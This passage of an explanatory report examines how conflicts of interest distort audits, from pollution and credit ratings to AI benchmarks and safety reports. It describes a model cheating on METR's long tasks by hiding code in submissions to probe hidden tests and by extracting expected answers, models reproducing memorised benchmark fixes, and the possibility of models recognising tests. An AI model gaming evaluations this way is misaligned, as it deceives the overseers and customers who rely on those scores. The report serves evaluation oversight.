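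The experiment cannot show which of the four changes caused the improvement, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Accuracy pay may have helped, since reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the others, when it began. But the timing was not randomised, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the jump. Back-checks may also have helped, since there is tentative evidence that auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a back-checker had visited one of their plants.

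Higher fees alone probably did little. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they were auditing, yet they reported differently under each. Duflo and colleagues estimate that auditing properly cost an auditor about $520 more per plant, while the average fee rose by only $420. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money without doing better audits.

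The trial had other limits. Under either system, about 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year. Two years may also be too short to see whether back-checkers would eventually collude with auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate the reform's gross cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit from cleaner air and water at $7,300.

### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Nobody has run a similar experiment on credit rating agencies, but their records allow a different comparison. Before the financial crisis, the banks that created complex debt securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. One such security, the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), pools many loans or bonds and divides the income into slices called tranches. Investors in the top tranche are paid first, so an agency may give that tranche its highest rating, AAA, even if much of the pool is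 risky. Banks wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible because investors would pay more for it.

The agencies gave banks free access to their rating software, so a bank often knew what an agency's model would allow before it asked for a rating. If the bank then disagreed with the agency, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another.

Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using data from one of the three major agencies. For each CDO, they compared the share the agency rated AAA with the share its own model would have rated AAA. The agency's share was larger for 84% of the CDOs, and on average it was 12.1 percentage points larger.

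The agency increased the AAA share most for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, 42.6% of the security would have been rated AAA under the model, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. In the highest fifth, the AAA share was 85.3%, and the agency had added almost nothing. The AAA shares presented to investors therefore differed much less than the model results did.

An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, for example if analysts know that a CDO has an experienced manager or carries insurance that the model leaves out. Griffin and Tang checked both explanations, and neither accounted for the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, which would be surprising if the analysts had been correcting the model's mistakes.

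The agency also fell short of its own stated default standards. Of the CDOs that closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met its AAA standard, and more than nine in ten met only the standard for AA, the next grade down. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB, a much lower grade, if the agency had followed both its model and its standards. At that rating, the securities in the sample would have been worth about $86 billion less. These figures come from a working paper. The published version, Griffin and Tang (2012), also reports the frequent upward adjustments and the worse downgrades that followed larger adjustments.

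None of this proves that the agency raised its ratings to please clients. According to the working paper, American regulators examined more than two million of the agencies' emails, and the evidence of mishandling consisted mainly of a few embarrassing messages. The agencies took this as support for their integrity, but Moore and colleagues' theory of unconscious bias would also predict it.

Other comparisons bear more directly on who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite another study by Griffin and Tang, which found that staff at one agency who monitored CDOs after the sale judged them more accurately than the more commercially minded team that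 had set the original ratings.

There is also some evidence of evaluator shopping, which would tend to leave inflated ratings on tranches that only one agency had rated. *Benmelech and Dlugosz The Credit Rating Crisis* (Ichimura, 2009), a discussion of Benmelech and Dlugosz's paper, reports their finding that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008 and had more severe downgrades. The pattern was strongest for tranches rated only by Standard & Poor's. It is consistent with shopping, but it doesn't show how many agencies each bank had approached.

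### Emissions tests and competing garages

In New York State, drivers take their cars to private garages for emissions tests. The state fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. Repairs are the more valuable business and can bring in thousands of dollars a year from one older car. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

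Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and adjusted for the car's mileage, age, make and model and for the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. That increase is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so it equals a little over 1% of failures. They estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have failed if no garage had had a rival that close.

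Garages in busy areas might have higher pass rates for reasons unrelated to leniency, so the researchers made several further comparisons. In one, they looked at 442 garages that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars and utility vans, and so could not lose customers to competitors. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby.

Another comparison used a rule change that made tests of newer cars harder to manipulate. A mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the codes stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take time to run again. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two checks incomplete, while newer cars could have only one. The link between competition and pass rates was strong for the older cars and almost disappeared for the newer ones. Most of the extra leniency seems to have occurred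 where the test was easiest to manipulate, so a more tamper-resistant test may limit the damage from a conflict of interest even if the conflict remains.

New garages responded most to competition. Where they had no close rivals, they were slightly stricter than established garages. But their pass rates rose by about 0.29 percentage points with each additional rival, compared with 0.07 points for established garages. About 40% of new garages closed within a year, so they urgently needed customers.

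Bennett and colleagues caution that they cannot be sure the relationship is causal, because garages choose where to open. They inferred leniency from pass rates and did not observe anyone cheating. Their estimate covers only the effect of extra competition. A garage with no rival within two blocks still wants the driver's repair business, so total leniency may be much larger. They cite earlier research on older exhaust-pipe tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should have failed passed fraudulently.

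The pattern persisted despite government enforcement. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover inspections of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. This result is consistent with Lizzeri's hopeful model of competition, because buyers in that model want to know a product's true quality, whereas a driver taking an emissions test wants to pass.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

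Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, probably had more reputation to lose than a new garage. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years in accounts that Andersen had approved. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost almost all its business. The conviction was not for the audits themselves, and a single case cannot show how much the fees influenced them. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and limited the other services that auditors could sell to audit clients. Companies continued to choose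 and pay their auditors. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but, as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not adopt the idea.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have a recent independent audit before they use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. The audit tests for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. In practice, the employer also makes the initial decision about whether the law covers its software.

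For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports at 18 and notices to applicants at 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may not have used automated tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. An outsider cannot tell an employer with nothing to report from one that is ignoring the law, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

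The audits compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Almost all the ratios that employers did publish were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law did not apply to them. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general.

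The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), which mentions problems with complaint handling and inaccurate reviews of companies' compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one.

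That comparison worked much like a back-check, except that the Comptroller was checking the regulator rather than the auditors. The Comptroller did not establish that all 17 possible violations broke the law. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department also did little to look for violations on its own initiative, although it has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

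Local Law 144 therefore provides less evidence than Gujarat does about whether paid auditors are lenient. It shows an earlier problem, which is that an employer may not need a lenient auditor if it controls whether an audit takes place and whether anybody sees the result.

### What applies to AI

Gujarat audit firms that worked under both systems changed their reporting with the terms of the job, and of all this evidence, that finding is the most likely to carry over to AI. An AI evaluator's good record under one arrangement is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave under another, such as a contract that lets the developer choose a replacement. Gujarat's qualification rules, limits on repeat work and threat of licence loss did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants chose and paid their auditors and nobody checked the readings.

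Credit rating also resembles AI evaluation in that experts combine formal results with their own judgement about a complicated product. Griffin and Tang could detect that the agency had been generous because they had both the model's output and the final rating. If an AI evaluator publishes only its overall conclusion, readers cannot tell how far its judgement departed from the test results, or in which direction.

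The factories' response depended on the regulator as well as on honest auditors. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity and often did. A more truthful report on an AI model would have less effect if no regulator or customer acted on it.

Leniency is also harder to detect statistically in AI evaluation. Bennett and colleagues needed millions of car tests to find an effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point. Evaluators examine far fewer frontier models, and the models differ so much that an unusually favourable record could easily reflect which models an evaluator happened to test rather than leniency. Having fewer reports also makes random checks less likely to catch an evaluator that falsifies them. If each report has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor that falsifies ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one checked, while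 an evaluator that falsifies two has a 36% chance.

Some AI evaluation results are easy to recheck. A second evaluator with the same version of a model can rerun a set of questions and compare the scores, or repeat a sample of harmful requests and count the refusals. This works only if the developer keeps that version available.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to check. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day and switch them off afterwards. Unannounced back-checks helped with that. But a model might recognise a test from its content, whoever runs it and whenever it takes place. A second evaluator using similar tests could then get the same reassuring result, and the two results would seem to confirm each other.

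Rare behaviour causes a similar problem even if the model cannot recognise tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of 100,000, and an evaluator claims to have run 1,000 conversations without seeing anything wrong. A back-checker who runs another 1,000 has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong either. That result would support the first report even if the evaluator had never run the test.

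## How do AI test scores rise without the system improving?

Repeating a test can show whether the first tester reported the score honestly, but even an honest score can be too high. Score inflation is a rise in reported scores, or in the share of favourable verdicts, that exceeds any real improvement in the system. The best-documented cases involve benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare their models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, notes that topping benchmark rankings can win customers and sometimes helps a company hire engineers and researchers.

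### The best of many tries

Every test score contains some luck, because a model might have done slightly better or worse on other, equally hard questions. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model and tests each one once. Some will score above their true quality and some below, so the luck roughly cancels out across all 27. If the developer publishes only the highest score, that score overstates the model's quality because it comes from the version that had the best luck.

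If random errors follow a normal distribution, a single score has about a 2.3% chance of being two or more standard errors above the truth. The chance that at least one of 27 versions scores that high is 1 − 0.9772²⁷, or about 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is two standard errors above the truth. The first few extra versions add the most. The expected excess is 0.56 standard errors with two versions, 1.54 with ten and 2.25 with fifty.

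In practice, versions are seldom equally good, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If true quality varies among the versions about as much as luck does, then on average half of the winner's lead over the average version is real, and the other half disappears when someone retests the winner.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena before it released its Llama 4 models. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against which opponents. A model that leads another by 100 points would be expected to beat it about 64% of the time.

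Singh and colleagues analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several unreleased versions at once and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images.

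They also ran an experiment on the live site, entering two identical copies of one model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95% margins, as is usual, the standard error is a little over 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would score a little over 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists for release, scored 1059 and 1097.

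LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is within the expected noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

The operators' reply is more convincing about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena said the 100-point figure depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's win rate in an even contest from 50% to 51.6%. The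 experiment with identical copies also suggests that luck alone adds tens of points at most. LMArena added that the bias fades as new votes arrive. But launch-day headlines use the early score, before the bias has faded.

Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. LMArena was defending its own product. It said that any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That defence is fair if the public gets the same version that wins the votes.

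When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, it entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena that it had customised to appeal to human voters. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena then added the standard version, which ranked 32nd a few days later, although The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the differences between models were often marginal. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not explicitly ban customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But readers had no notice that the score did not apply to the model they could download.

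Meta denied inflating its scores. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he was leaving to found his own company and was generally critical of Meta's AI work. His account is still strong evidence of deliberate gaming, because he was a senior insider and it fits what LMArena had already found.

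A developer can also train a model specifically for the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Singh and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of questions in the style of Chatbot Arena. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard.

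### Leaked answers and broken tests

Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, and perhaps the answers, during training. The model can then score higher from memory without getting better at new problems. Training on questions that resemble the test is a milder form of contamination.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark the company helped create. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source software projects. The model reads a bug report and the code as it stood at the time, then writes a fix. Hidden tests check whether the fix works without breaking anything else. Because the projects are public, the original fixes are often in developers' training data.

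To look for contamination, OpenAI had one of its models prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 rounds per problem. For some problems, all three reproduced either the original human fix or exact details of the problem's wording. In one case, the Google model did so when given little more than the problem's ID number.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and 82 of the problems had serious faults, which is 59.4% of those examined and about 16% of the whole benchmark. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the bug report didn't mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the report described only one.

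Faults like these lower the score of a model that relies on skill alone, but they can favour a model that has memorised the original fix, which may include the arbitrary name that the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning included a memorised detail from the project's later release notes. If memorisation explained all 31 successes, it would account for 6.2 percentage points of the model's score. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI did not show that memorisation explained all 31 successes, but a rise of that size is hard to treat as progress when memorisation could account for it.

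The audit was better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, because it covered only problems that a strong model often failed. The model would tend to pass a test that accepts bad work, so the audit was less likely to include it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then found serious faults in that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the faults again involved strict tests or incomplete instructions, which lower scores. But engineers judged that for 9.4% of the tasks, the most common fault was a test that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI's automated review put this share at 4.1%.

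The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would score only 70%. The top model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, possibly through lenient tests, good guesses or memory. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

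Contamination can be accidental, since developers train on enormous collections of public text and code that may include test answers. A developer that wanted a higher score could also leave the answers in on purpose, and an outsider could not tell which had happened from the score alone.

### When the model cheats

When a tester catches a model copying an answer, the choice of how to score it can greatly change the result. METR (2026) faced this choice in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon is not how long the model can run on its own.

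METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In its usual set-up, METR detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

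A model's score can depend on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%. If the tester discards the five cheating attempts, the rate is three out of five, or 60%. If cheating counts as success, it is 80%. Since the time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, these tasks would be within the model's horizon under the second and third rules but not the first.

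METR's actual results varied even more:

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the highest figure equals nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

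Each of the three rules is open to reasonable objections. Counting cheating as failure enforces the terms of the task, but it understates the ability of a model that cheated when it could have solved the problem honestly. Counting it as success gives a stolen answer the same credit as one the model worked out. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, and in this case it also left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

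METR concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied that the model's software skills were probably not far beyond those of its best rivals. It also noted that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so another tester using the same tasks and scoring rule might get a different result.

### The software around the model

During a test, a model always runs inside a harness, the software that determines which tools it can use, what it can remember between steps and how it handles a long conversation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the same model's results under two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions.

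The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations to save space. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort:

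| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

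OpenAI had argued in July that the generic harness treated its models unfairly. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI said the higher score better reflects what customers get because its own products use these settings.

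ARC Prize accepts that this is legitimate to measure, but it also wants a common interface so that companies can be compared fairly. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games without special help. This is a good-faith disagreement about method, and ARC Prize now publishes both results with clear labels. The effect also extends beyond OpenAI's models. Nvidia built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

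Many reports misleadingly compared scores from different harnesses, setting Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, but about 37 points of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

Choosing the best of several runs had a small effect here too. Forlini reports that Astra's score was 98.6% in OpenAI's draft announcement and 99.99% in the live version. The first figure matches ARC Prize's adapter result at maximum effort, and the second is close to the adapter result of 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably switched to the best of the six runs. A note in the announcement says that its scores are the maximum at any effort level.

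Scores can also rise because the tester changes its own software. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* warns that the organization significantly upgraded its harness for that benchmark in February 2026, so a model tested afterwards may have had an advantage over one tested before. On a dangerous-capability test, a weaker harness makes a model look safer.

### When a developer owns the test

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). The public learned only around the time of the o3 announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which Epoch AI created.

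Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions, except for a reserved set that Epoch AI was still completing. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 and received shortly before the o3 announcement.

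More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and The Decoder reported that they did not know about OpenAI's role even after that announcement. Epoch AI conceded that its contract would have let it tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. One of its contractors complained publicly in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

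Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI broke that agreement or that o3's score was false. But a developer can gain from owning a test without training on it. If it can test every version of a model on the problems during development, it can keep the version that scores best, and luck will somewhat inflate that score because it is the best of many. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI used the problems for this kind of checking, which competitors without the problems could not do.

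Epoch AI made two main changes. It promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. It also reserved 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, although OpenAI would still see the questions.

If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions its developer has than on the 50 reserved problems, whose solutions the developer doesn't have, the higher score is suspect. But 50 problems are too few to reveal a small difference. If the two sets are equally hard and a model solves about a quarter of the problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points.

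### How a reader can detect inflation

An outsider can rarely prove a developer's motive. Meta's customised entry looks like deliberate gaming, and LeCun's account supports that reading. Private testing on Chatbot Arena inflates scores through ordinary selection, even when the developer sincerely wants to release its best model. The disputes over cheating and harnesses are about method, and each side has a defensible case, but a developer can choose a defensible method because it gives a better score. Readers therefore need enough detail to detect inflation whatever its cause.

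If a developer says how many versions it tested, a reader who knows the standard error can roughly correct the winning score. For example, if the developer tested 27 similar versions, the reader can subtract up to two standard errors. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena instead promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived, but only if the provider had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The best of ten equally good versions would not get this label, even though its score would be about one and a half standard errors too high on average.

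The fewer questions a test has, the larger the standard error of its scores. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that several scores had changed after publication. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the score listed for a rival, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. According to Epoch AI, that tier has 43 problems, two of them public. The percentages fit a test on the other 41, with 36, 32 and then 34 correct answers, so the drop of nearly ten points was probably a difference of four problems.

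Astra's reported hallucination rate, the share of answers in which it made things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report omits the number of questions in this test. Chance could easily explain a difference of that size between two separate samples of 200 questions, but not between two samples of 5,000. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models.

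Testers should also report which attempts they excluded or reclassified, which refusals they counted as wrong answers, and why. For example, METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol let a reader who disagrees with its standard rule use another. If an AI model graded the answers, the report should identify it, since AI graders make mistakes.

A description of the harness should list the tools, memory, effort level and exact model version, and say whether customers can buy that combination. OpenAI at one point raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5% in its announcement. The company later told Forlini that the higher score came from a reasoning level it does not sell for that model, and that it was considering restoring the original. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised that scores changed in the last hours before a launch, but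 he would like companies to explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a result.

Readers need to know who paid for the test, who owns it, and who could see the questions and answers beforehand. Epoch AI's FrontierMath page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. The page also reports that an update in June 2026 corrected errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the update come from different tests.

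## Have incentives distorted the safety results that AI companies report?

Readers with enough detail can correct an inflated benchmark score, but safety reports are harder to correct because their conclusions often rest on data that only the company holds. The strongest evidence of distortion therefore comes from an outsider who sees the private data and finds the public account misleading. An outsider who finds only that a company's argument does not support its conclusion provides weaker evidence, because the conclusion may still be true. Suspicious timing is weaker still, such as when a company relaxes a safety rule shortly before one of its models would have broken it.

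### How defensible choices add up

The company that wants to launch a model usually chooses the tests, decides how much effort to put into elicitation, sets the threshold for concern and writes the conclusion, so it can reach a reassuring result without reporting a false number.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least half of 100 dangerous tasks. One model would complete 57 with several weeks of skilled elicitation, but the developer's team has only one week and gets it to complete 52. In four of those, the model needed a hint or skipped a step, so the team counts them as failures. The developer reports that the model scored 48% and did not reach the threshold. Each decision is defensible, but a reader who sees only that report cannot know that the model would have scored 57% with more weeks of testing.

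### What METR found inside Anthropic

The clearest case concerns how much AI is speeding up AI development. If models greatly accelerate their own improvement, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared safeguards. METR investigated this acceleration at Anthropic and published the results on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

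METR's assessment of Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used to train models), records of staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. In a small number of cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

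METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, those with a clear goal and a checkable result. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project held this view.

Part of the evidence was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. If it had risen by 10 points a year before that date and 19 points a year afterwards, for example, the acceleration would be 1.9. The result depends on which models and assumptions go into the calculation:

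| Measure | Estimated acceleration | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | Relies partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted |
| AECI, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score |
| AECI, other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Most of these fit the data about equally well |
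| AECI, Anthropic's earlier published figure | 1.7 | Leaves out the newest unreleased models |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 | Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks |

The 1.7 comes from Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Three such models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An outsider who tracks only public releases would therefore miss some of the acceleration.

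The comparison also depends on the earlier rate. METR acknowledged that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. In the example above, if the normal rate was 12 points a year instead of 10, the acceleration would be only about 1.6.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this because its understanding of possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

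Anthropic's staff reported far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for a training run to finish, and some of the extra experiments will produce nothing useful.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by thezvi in a newsletter on AI, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR also published several reasons why its figure could be too high. Both points are some evidence against the concern that donor funding gives METR an interest in alarming results.

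### What Anthropic had told the public in August

In an August risk report that covered the same subject, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR also read the private version, which was less definite and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a possibility the public wording did not convey. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators pointed to a speedup of 1.97 times. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

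METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.2, and readers could not tell which was closer to the actual figure.

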